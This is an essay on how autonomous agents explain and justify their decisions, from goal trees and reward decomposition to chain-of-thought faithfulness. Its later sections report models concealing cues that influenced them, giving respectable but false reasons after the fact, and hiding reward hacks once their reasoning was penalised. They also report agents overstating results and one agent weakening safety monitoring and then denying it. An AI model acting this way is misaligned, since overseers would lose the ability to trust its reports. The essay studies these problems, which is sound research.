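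The agent turns a question into a cue and retrieves the decisions that match it. This is difficult because people often ask about outcomes instead of decisions. "Why is the convoy late?" matches nothing in the robot's memory, since the robot never decided when the convoy should leave. It has to trace the delay back to its decision to abandon the watch. Finally, it explains what it found in words the listener understands, with no more detail than the reasons require. Langley expects people to find accounts of whole plans easier to follow than accounts of single actions. Some planners build plans in layers, so an agent can answer either that it was taking a soldier to the aid post or that it turned left to avoid a ditch.

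Military researchers built agents with some of these abilities decades ago. Debrief (Johnson, 1994) stored the states of simulated combat pilots throughout a mission so that they could justify their actions afterwards. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a US Army training game in which the user plays a captain in charge of about 120 soldiers. After a mission, the user can replay it, click on any of her soldiers and choose questions from a menu. She may need to ask why a soldier acted as he did because the software divides each order into tasks, and those into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building becomes one task for the squad that secures the perimeter and another for the unit that goes in, then a task for each floor and each room. When a soldier enters a room, the connection with her order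 may be hard to see, and van Lent and colleagues worried that users would blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused.

Langley credits these early agents with recording their decisions and answering questions, including what-if questions. But they followed procedures people had written instead of making their own plans, and they did not explain why one activity was preferable to another, which is the comparison the captain most needs. Researchers have since developed four families of methods that can supply it, each from a different kind of record.

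### Reading answers off beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its reasons as explicit data. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, put such an agent on top of an ordinary control system. The agent makes the high-level choices, and the control system handles steering and other fast reactions. They want reports after an accident or a near miss to cover what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve, both of which a BDI agent can look up. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe the usual procedure, in which a log preserves the agent's past mental states and actions,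 and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from it on request. The selection matters because not every belief or goal in the log helps the listener.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses a goal-plan tree to select what goes into an explanation. The tree has a goal at the top, ways of achieving it as branches, and actions at the tips. Some branches require every step below them, others require a choice of one, and each option can have a condition. In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. To explain an action, the procedure works up the tree from that action and collects the goals above it, the conditions that made it possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options. If the agent passed over an available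 option, the procedure adds the agent's preference for the one it chose.

The agent gives six factors when asked why it fetched its own staff card, including that Ann was out and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two: it had a card of its own, and it preferred using that one. The second answer leaves out any reason that applies equally to both actions, because such a reason cannot explain the choice between them.

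The captain's robot could use the same procedure if its tree offered a choice between watching the crossing and helping the soldier, and below "help" a choice between calling a medic and carrying him. If she asks why it loaded the soldier instead of calling a medic, it replies that it wanted to get him to the aid post, that its cargo deck was free and that the radio was dead. It leaves out the wound and its preference for helping over watching, because both would also have been reasons to call a medic. If she asks why it loaded him instead of watching the crossing, it includes both. Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how much shorter these contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

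He then recruited 161 people to test the explanations and randomly assigned each person to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and rated how much they trusted each system and whether it had done what it should. He removed those who failed an attention check or rated their trust inconsistently, and analysed the remaining 104.

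Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation on this measure. At the end, Winikoff showed everyone both versions. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the other two.

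Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He also plausibly explains why the contrastive ones sometimes disappointed people. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot had not thrown the pancake to flip it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had never imagined the robot throwing a pancake would have wanted that fact. He recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. The groups had only about 35 people each. They read about systems that behaved properly, so the study cannot show whether explanations would help people notice when a system is wrong.

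The weakest part of a BDI account is the preference. Winikoff's basic procedure infers that the agent preferred kitchen coffee from the fact that it could have gone to the shop and didn't. By the same inference, the robot preferred helping to watching, but the captain could have worked that out from finding the crossing unwatched. Designers can attach values to the branches so that the agent can report what made one option better, but then they have to defend those values. The tree also goes back only as far as the belief that the soldier was wounded, so the agent can't use it to explain how the vision system arrived at that belief.

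### Splitting a score into reasons

Many agents have no tree of goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and stores what it has learned as Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then continues as usual, with later rewards counting slightly less. Comparing two Q-values shows which action the agent prefers, but not why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues propose keeping a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The agent still chooses by their total, but people can now see how much each type of reward contributes to it.

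Suppose the captain's robot values saving the wounded soldier at 100 and a successful watch at 40. If it carries the soldier first, he survives with probability 0.8, and the robot gets back and completes the watch with probability 0.5. If it watches first, the watch succeeds with probability 0.9, but the soldier survives with probability 0.3.

| | Casualty | Scouting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty first | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 100 |
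| Scouting first | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 66 |
| Difference | +50 | −16 | +34 |

The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. For each reward type c it gives Δc = Qc(s, a₁) − Qc(s, a₂), where s is the situation and a₁ and a₂ are the two actions. Some agents have too many types for such a row to be readable. The reward function for the computer game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which an agent can compute in four steps:

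1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences to get the disadvantage d. Here d = 16.
2. Take positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. These are the critical reasons in favour, written MSX⁺. The casualty term alone is enough, because 50 > 16.
3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from its sum to get v, the advantage that would remain without it. Here v = 50 − 50 = 0.
4. Take negative differences, largest first, until their total size exceeds v. These are the critical reasons against, written MSX⁻, and they show why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed. Here scouting is the only one.

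With two reward types, this does not shorten the explanation. But if the robot also gained 6 by staying off an exposed ridge and lost 9 in battery charge, d would rise to 25, the casualty term would still outweigh it, and the explanation would include neither the ridge nor the battery.

The same numbers show what would have changed the decision. If a successful watch were worth W, the robot would carry the soldier first whenever 80 + 0.5W > 30 + 0.9W, which means whenever W is below 125. It would therefore have stayed if the watch were worth over a quarter more than the soldier's life, or if he had a better than 0.64 chance of surviving until the watch was over. The captain can dispute the values with her superior and the chances with a medic.

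Separate Q-values can mislead if the agent learns each one as though it would pursue that type of reward alone from then on, as one earlier method does. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. The agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept moving sideways into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect both the treasure and some gold later, although it would never take a route that led to both. A robot trained like this would overrate its chance of completing the watch after picking up the soldier, because its scouting value would be calculated as though it could put him down again and drive straight back.

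Their remedy is to update the value for every reward type using the action that is best overall. They proved that the separate values then converge to the correct ones when the agent keeps them in a table. For neural networks, they offer experiments but no proof. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later systems that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation, but none of this work justifies the values themselves.

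### Changing the listener's model

The robot's plan may puzzle the captain simply because she lacks a fact. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complain that planners explain themselves in a "soliloquy", reasoning from their own model of the task although the listener has a different one. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goals, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The robot's plan π* has the lowest cost in the robot's model, Mᴿ, but another plan may have a lower cost in the human's model, Mᴴ.

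They define an explanation as a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which must agree with Mᴿ. It is complete if π* is optimal in the changed model M̂, that is, if C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), where C is the cost of a plan and C* the lowest cost of any plan. The best explanation is the complete one with the fewest changes. If the captain knows about the casualty but not about the radio, then in her model the robot should have called a medic and kept watching. The single change "the radio was dead" rules out that plan. If no other plan in her model has a lower cost than carrying him, the explanation is complete, and the robot can leave out the tourniquet.

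The smallest explanation of a plan can fail when the person who received it learns more about the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to answer her. But if she later discovers that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because as far as she knows the robot never lowered it. A slightly longer explanation would tell her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Nothing else she learns about the robot could then make the plan look wrong to her.

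Finding the smallest explanation requires a search through possible models, which grows quickly as the number of differences between the two models increases. In a standard block-stacking test domain, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations were often short, though. In another domain, one or two corrections out of ten were enough.

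The robot also has to know what the captain believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did, that her model had the same format as the robot's, and that she could plan as well as the robot could. Even then, several explanations may tie for the fewest corrections. The theory treats these as equivalent, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people valued some more than others. The number of corrections is therefore an imperfect guide to what a listener wants to hear.

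Model reconciliation has a more serious limitation as a way of justifying actions, because it only moves the listener towards the robot's model. If the soldier was just resting and the captain knows it, the robot will "correct" her by telling her that he was wounded. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow for a later dialogue in which the person updates the robot instead. The procedure treats goals the same way. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, describes the human's model as an estimate of the robot's. If the robot cares little about scouting, the smallest correction may be to tell the captain so. She will then understand why it left, but may decide never to send it out again. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that a planner free to depart from its own model could pick whichever falsehood made its plan look best.

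### Answering in terms of norms

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) starts from rules instead of goals or rewards. In its example, a robot is shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. One rule requires it to leave the shop with as many of these items as possible, and a higher-priority rule forbids it to leave with anything it has not paid for. The paper expresses both rules in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually", and the robot computes the course of action that breaks them least. It counts violations separately for each object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one.

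When the user asks why something happened, the robot checks whether it did happen, and then whether it could have been avoided. If it could, the robot constructs an alternative course of action and compares the rules that the alternative would break with the rules that the robot actually broke. If the user asks why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot admits that buying the watch would have been just as good.

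The captain's robot could answer her in the same form, saying that it could have kept watching, but that would have left a wounded soldier untreated, which is worse than leaving a crossing unwatched. Under strict priorities, the robot would have left its post even if the watch had been worth more than 125, whereas under reward decomposition it would have stayed.

Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read transcripts of such conversations. In some, the robot gave its full answers. In others, it gave vague answers that did not specify the rules or the alternatives, or stated the rules in wording close to the raw logic. People found the full answers easier to understand than the other two kinds, and felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot that gave full answers more to obey norms than the one that recited logic, but its lead over the vague robot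 was not quite significant (p = 0.06). These are ratings of written conversations about a shop, so they are weak evidence about how an officer would receive such an answer.

The method is limited more by its assumptions than by the study. It assumes a deterministic world in which the robot knows exactly what each action will lead to, so it cannot represent a 0.8 chance of survival. It translates only simple rules into English. It also assumes that the robot always follows the best course of action under its rules, so it never considers that the alternative may have been better, and a robot that had misapplied its rules could not tell the captain that it had.

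### Are explaining and obeying enough?

Kasenberg and colleagues present their system as a working version of Langley's justified agency. Langley hypothesizes that explainable agency and normative agency are together enough for justified agency, because norms resemble goals. If an agent can already explain its actions by its goals, and designers encode norms the same way they encode goals, its explanations should include the norms automatically.

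Langley insists that this is an empirical claim and does not follow from his definitions. To test it, he would extend an existing agent in two separate ways, one for explaining and one for following norms, and check that each works. He would then merge the two and see whether the combined agent gives acceptable answers to questions about norms. He says it might not, because norms may demand richer explanations than goals do, planning with them may take a different kind of reasoning, and questions about them may need new forms of answer. Kasenberg and colleagues' system is only indirect evidence, because they designed its explanations around norms from the start.

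Suppose the ward agent's programmers read the hospital's policy on withholding drugs, worked out a haemoglobin limit that complies with it, and put only the limit into the software. The agent follows the policy and can accurately explain that the patient's haemoglobin fell below the limit, so it has both of the abilities that Langley requires. But it cannot justify the hold by citing the policy, because the policy played no part in its decision. The hypothesis is plausible only for agents that follow norms by reasoning about them, which is the design Langley has in mind. Many agents will instead comply because somebody chose their thresholds or training data carefully.

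An agent that reasons explicitly about norms is also easier to correct. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats an action as morally justifiable if normative reasons support it sufficiently. When such an agent overlooks a reason or ranks two of them wrongly, someone can supply the reason or fix the ranking, and the agent's judgement improves case by case. If the physician thinks the ward agent gives too little weight to clots, she can tell it so. If the agent just applied the haemoglobin limit, she could only ask the programmers for a different number.

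### Agents that run on language models

Many agents now run on a language model, which writes text, calls tools such as a database search, reads the results and continues. These agents have no goal tree, separate Q-values or ranked rules to consult, so any account of what they did has to start from the trace, which is a log of the tool calls, the results and the intermediate text.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares traces with feature attribution, an older method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a single output. Attribution worked well for a classifier that sorted job advertisements. For agents, it could rank the kinds of fault associated with failure, but it could not find the fault in a particular run, as reading the trace could. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, runs in which the agent lost track of the situation succeeded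 38 per cent of the time, and the other runs 74 per cent. The pattern did not recur in 33 runs of web tasks, but only two of those succeeded, so there was little to compare. The agents used 2025 models that are far behind today's, so their failure rates are out of date, but the kind of fault still matters for accounts. A ward agent that had read the morning's haemoglobin and never registered the 19:40 result could give a sensible reason for giving the dose, and only the trace would show that the reason relied on a reading that was hours old.

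Chaduvula and colleagues point out that the intermediate text is the agent's own report and may not match what drove its behaviour, even though it looks like a ready-made explanation. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the tool call, the result and the change of plan that followed, and flagging any mismatch. Their version of the Minimal Explanation Packet adds signs of whether the account is reliable, such as whether the agent behaves the same way when someone replays the run.

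Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn this kind of comparison into a procedure. Their software breaks the user's goal into small requirements. At each step of the trace, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled in its next action, and what evidence the agent had for each. Every proposal must point to a specific log entry, and ordinary code discards any whose pointer is missing or of the wrong type. The code then compares behaviour with evidence and labels each requirement. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report alone.

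If the ward agent ran on a language model, one requirement might be to establish whether the patient's haemoglobin had fallen. The procedure would label the agent "ungrounded" if it withheld the dose before any result came back, because it would have treated the matter as settled without evidence. The label would be "missed external evidence" if the agent asked the laboratory again for a result it already had, and "self grounded" if it relied only on its own notes. The procedure counts relying only on notes as consistent behaviour, which seems generous, but the physician can at least tell from the label that nothing outside the agent supports the claim.

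Vineis and colleagues ran the procedure on 548 traces of agents answering research questions, and had people write reference reports for 32 of them. Compared with these references, the procedure's reports scored 0.816 out of 1 on a strict measure that counted a requirement as wrong if any detail of it was wrong. When the same language model was asked to fill in the whole report, it scored 0.061. The model was small, which explains part of the gap, and a stronger one would probably do better unaided. They also asked the model to explain the raw trace in plain prose without first producing a report. Human readers judged only 22 per cent of those explanations good overall, while a language model acting as judge approved 83 per cent, so a hospital that used one model to check another's explanations would apparently accept many that its staff would reject.

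Vineis and colleagues stress that the procedure can explain only what the trace contains. An agent that scores its options one by one produces a comparison as it does so, and only has to save it. A language model can place the hold without writing anything about paging the physician, and the trace then cannot establish whether it rejected that option or never considered it. The hospital could require the agent to log its alternatives before every hold, but what it writes might not reflect what actually determines its choice.

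## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An account is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that actually produced the action. The physician cannot establish this by reading the ward agent's notice closely, because an agent that writes well can write well about a reason it never used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful account. They are concerned with chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, but the conditions make sense for any agent:

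- Each stated reason made a difference. If replacing a step with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged, the step was idle.
- The conclusion depended on the stated reasoning. The agent did not reach it some other way and then compose reasoning to fit.
- The account includes every factor that was critical to the decision.
- The reasoning is sound. Barez and colleagues hold this condition more loosely, since a model that reasons badly can still report its bad reasoning accurately.

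An account is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for a decision, even if those reasons were mistaken. If a robot turned back because mud on its lens made a resting soldier look wounded, its report that it turned back for a casualty is faithful, though wrong about the soldier. If it turned back because of a navigation fault but cites the real wound of a soldier it met on the way, its report is unfaithful, even if every statement in it is true. Plausibility, by contrast, depends on what the captain already believes about robots and casualties.

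For an account to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require a model to report only the internal calculations that were causally important. A justification needs more than that. Suppose the ward agent calculated the risk of a clot but would have withheld the dose however high that risk was. An account that left out clots would be faithful, but the physician would still need to know about the risk.

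Many researchers assume that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, and estimate that 217 of them rely on it as a record of how a model really reasons. Among the 35 medical papers, the figure was 14.

### Is a rationalisation good enough?

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues defend accounts that do not report how the agent decided. Their method, AI rationalisation, explains an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They argue that people often lack conscious access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, and that others still accept these accounts as offering some insight into the speaker's mind. A machine that did the same, they say, would be easy for non-experts to follow and quick enough to explain itself during a task. They grant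 that this sacrifices accuracy, and that people who need a more accurate explanation may have to add other methods.

In one experiment, twelve people thought aloud as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which the player must cross a busy map without hitting anything. The researchers used these remarks to train a neural network to comment on any move in the game. On test moves, it produced the kind of remark that suited the move and the situation 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. The network had no information about how the playing agent chose its moves, so its accuracy is not evidence that its remarks gave the agent's real reasons.

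Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values it assigned to its options. People were most satisfied with the rationalising robot, which one participant compared to a friend. They were least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers, although it came closest to reporting what determined its choices.

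Langley accepts only explanations that give genuine insight into the decision. He concedes that people's reports about themselves are seldom perfect, but thinks they often give important insight into how they decided. He concludes that agents should make their decisions in a transparent way, which rules out opaque policies learned from large sets of training data.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a more recent defence of after-the-fact accounts. It argues that people explain what they said by giving reasons that would make sense of it, rather than by describing their neural activity, and that a language model can do the same. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a trace of every artificial neuron, but faithfulness does not require such a trace. The driver who says he ran red lights because his friend was sick doesn't need to describe his neurons, but his account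 is unfaithful if he always drives like that.

The captain's next decision is a useful test of the two positions. At 15:40 the robot is at the aid post, back in radio contact, and she has to decide whether to send it to the crossing again. The robot reported that it turned back because of the casualty. If that was the real reason, it will probably reach the crossing this time unless it meets another casualty. If a navigation fault turned it round, it may well turn round again at the same bend, and she will have held the convoy for a report that never comes. A rationalisation would hide the fault, which she needs to know about to make this decision.

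Langley's standard is therefore the right one for the captain. Ehsan and colleagues' argument is stronger for the medic who is lifting the soldier off the cargo deck and wants to know whether the robot is about to move. The comparison with human rationalisation is also less reassuring than it seems, because a captain can judge her sergeant's doubtful excuse against what she knows of him and of people in general, but she has no such background knowledge of the robot.

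### Planting a cue

Nobody can simply look up a language model's reasons, so researchers introduce a cause that they control and see whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
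3. Count the cue as influential if the model switches to C.
4. In those cases only, check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a cue in which the agent acknowledges the cue in its reasoning. A hospital could test its ward agent on 100 old cases by adding a line to each chart saying that a senior colleague expects the opposite of the agent's original decision. If the agent switches in 40 cases and gives the colleague's view as a reason in 10 of them, the rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent.

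That figure needs correcting because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the hospital reruns the cases without the extra line and 8 of the 100 decisions switch anyway, the line probably caused only about 32 of the 40 switches. If all ten admissions are among those 32, the rate rises to 31 per cent. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes a similar correction for models that favour certain options from the start. The models in that study chose the wrong option about 22 per cent of the time before any cue mentioned it, so only the increase above that level counts as the cue's effect.

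The uncorrected figures also show that leaving the colleague out of an account is only weak evidence that he had no influence. If the agent never mentions him when the line had no effect, 90 of the 100 accounts leave him out, and he influenced the decision in 30 of those. The physician would put the chance that he swayed the decision at 40 per cent before reading an account, and should still put it at 33 per cent after reading one that doesn't mention him. An admission is far more informative, which is one reason to keep reading chains of thought even if they are often unfaithful. Young notes that Baker and colleagues have argued that they can remain very useful for monitoring.

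An agent that passes the test by admitting every planted cue may still hide other influences. Barez and colleagues also mention a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. If the senior colleague and the haemoglobin both affected the decision, an account that omits the colleague may still be accurate about the haemoglobin.

### What the tests have found

Turpin and colleagues published an influential early version of the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to support the choice. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

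Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of cue to test two models that had such training. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Their unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so an account that looks thorough may not be honest.

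Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, up from 39 per cent in the earlier study. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit this time, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

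The choice of judge makes a large difference even within Young's own data. The main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The alternative method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent with the main judge and 82.6 per cent with the alternative method. For cues about a professor's opinion, it rose from 54 to 97 per cent, which moved them from among the least acknowledged cues to the most acknowledged.

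The stricter question is better for someone who has to answer for a decision. If the ward agent writes that a senior colleague expects a hold, but that the haemoglobin alone would have been enough, a search for phrases would count the explanation as faithful because it mentions the colleague, even though it denies that he mattered. Young did not check either method against human judgements, so the percentages are best read as rough.

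Young also compared the models' working with their final answers, using a cruder count based on keywords. The models referred to the cue in their working about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the working anyway. Whatever the cause, a nurse who sees only the notice would miss an influence that the hospital's programmers could see plainly in the log.

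Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Models trained to reason did better than others on this test but were still not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so the written steps cannot be how it got the answer. They consider such reasoning partly useful because the answer is right, and reserve "actively misleading" for reasoning that hides a cue.

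Agents that don't use language models can have the same problem. In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) evaluated several kinds of explanation for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the causal explanations had problems with faithfulness. In tests with people, the results for predicting an agent's behaviour differed from the results for understanding it. The captain should care most about prediction, because she has to decide where to send the robot next. She would have better reason to trust an agent that reports the same numbers it uses to choose, as in reward decomposition, than one whose explanations come from a second model of its behaviour.

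### Asking the agent afterwards

Most of these experiments examine what a model writes while it works out an answer, but the captain asks her question after the event. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, studied this situation by inserting a reason into a model's private reasoning, letting it answer, and then asking it why it gave that answer.

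Hao and colleagues gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. When asked for those scientists, the models normally included Einstein over 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence ruling Einstein out into the model's reasoning, worded as if the model had written it. Some of these sentences gave an outrageous reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, and others a mild one, that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited his name. With such sentences inserted, the models included the expected item only 7 to 44 per cent of the time across all the requests, so what a model writes in its reasoning can affect what it does.

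When asked why they had left the item out, the models gave the outrageous planted reason in 1 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the mild one in 14 to 71 per cent. Otherwise they tended to give a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues apparently asked the question after every planted sentence, even if the model had ignored it and listed Einstein anyway. This would make the admission rates somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which ignored the sentence most often.

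This result gives the physician a reason to read the original log before she asks the agent for an explanation. If the agent reasoned at 19:40 that a hold would avoid a call to a busy pharmacist, it may well cite haemoglobin when she asks the next morning. Agents also misreport their work outside experiments like this one. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents had overstated their results in write-ups of their own research. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A false denial is easier to expose than a false reason, because a decision record can show what an agent did without establishing why.

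### Training an agent to give better-looking reasons

If a hospital found bad reasons in its agent's log and trained the agent to stop giving them, the agent might still act on them. *Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

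These percentages measure different things, and the 61 per cent is easy to misread as a fall in cheating. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the model's reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant. The likely cause is therefore the pressure on the reasoning, although this is one small run.

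Chen and colleagues found something similar without any such pressure. They trained models in a setting that rewarded using the cue, and the models learned to use it but, as Young reports, mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. A hospital should therefore correct the decision that a bad reason led to, but be very wary of marking down the agent for stating the reason, because the agent may then make the same decisions and leave the reason out of its notices.

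### Checking an account against the model's internal states

Readers cannot tell from the text of an account whether the model used a reason it did not mention. Some researchers therefore examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading the input and writing each word.

These checks can show that a model's account of its reasoning is false. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. In another case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but analysis of its internal states showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

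Confirming an account is harder. One can start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's reason from its internal states, and checking whether the prediction matches the written reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that the result depends on when the probe reads those states. Before the model has written any reasoning, a match must come from information already in the model. Afterwards, the internal states also contain the reasoning it has just written, so the probe may only be detecting that text. For example, if the ward agent had already written its notice about bleeding, a probe that detected "bleeding" would be weak evidence that bleeding was the agent's real reason.

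Even a reason that an agent had before it acted may not have affected what it did. Eftekharizadeh tested this with four small language models by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three of the models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four attributed them to the expert less than 2 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4 per cent of the time. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the cue was still influencing the explanations inside the models, even when they didn't mention it.

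The model's internal states contained the cue, since a simple statistical model could recover from them, with high accuracy, which option the expert had named. In the most promising case, altering the corresponding pattern in those states also changed how the model began its explanation. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so that the resulting pattern carried no information about the cue. Altering that pattern reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the cue's apparent influence was a by-product of the method. A more common control, which alters a random pattern of similar shape, would have missed this.

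One model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the result is in doubt because the real and scrambled alterations differed in size. Eftekharizadeh takes the failures to mean only that the experiment did not establish an influence, since the cue may have affected the explanations by a route that nobody tested.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks a model's internal states through the whole chain of thought and compares how they change with how the text changes. In faithful chains, the two change in more similar ways, particularly near the end. A detector then compares new reasoning with the pattern found in faithful examples. This could help a hospital pick out suspicious explanations for a person to review, but someone first has to decide which examples are faithful, and any mistakes they make will affect the detector's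 results.

Several studies have found that models explain their own internal states better than other models can, but this isn't evidence that a model can observe its own reasoning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already works in its own internal format and another model would have to translate it.

For the ward agent, a well-controlled internal check could show that signs of bleeding, or the bed number, influenced a particular decision to withhold the drug. It could not rule out every other influence or show whether bleeding was a good enough reason. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents its model from a supplier may not have.

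The hospital can still run a cruder test on a copy of the case. If the agent gave the fall in haemoglobin as its reason, the staff can replace the 19:40 result with a normal one and run the case several times. If the agent keeps withholding the dose, the fall was not necessary for its decision, and the physician should ask what else in the chart would have led it to withhold the dose. If the agent gives the dose, but still withholds it in reruns with the original result, the haemoglobin did matter, though perhaps not as the only reason.

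## When people accept an agent's account, and when they should

A nurse with an emergency on her hands will not rerun the ward agent's case with a different blood result. She reads the notice and either leaves the hold in place or overrides it. Many researchers have studied what makes people in her position accept a machine's account, but "accept" can mean at least four things:

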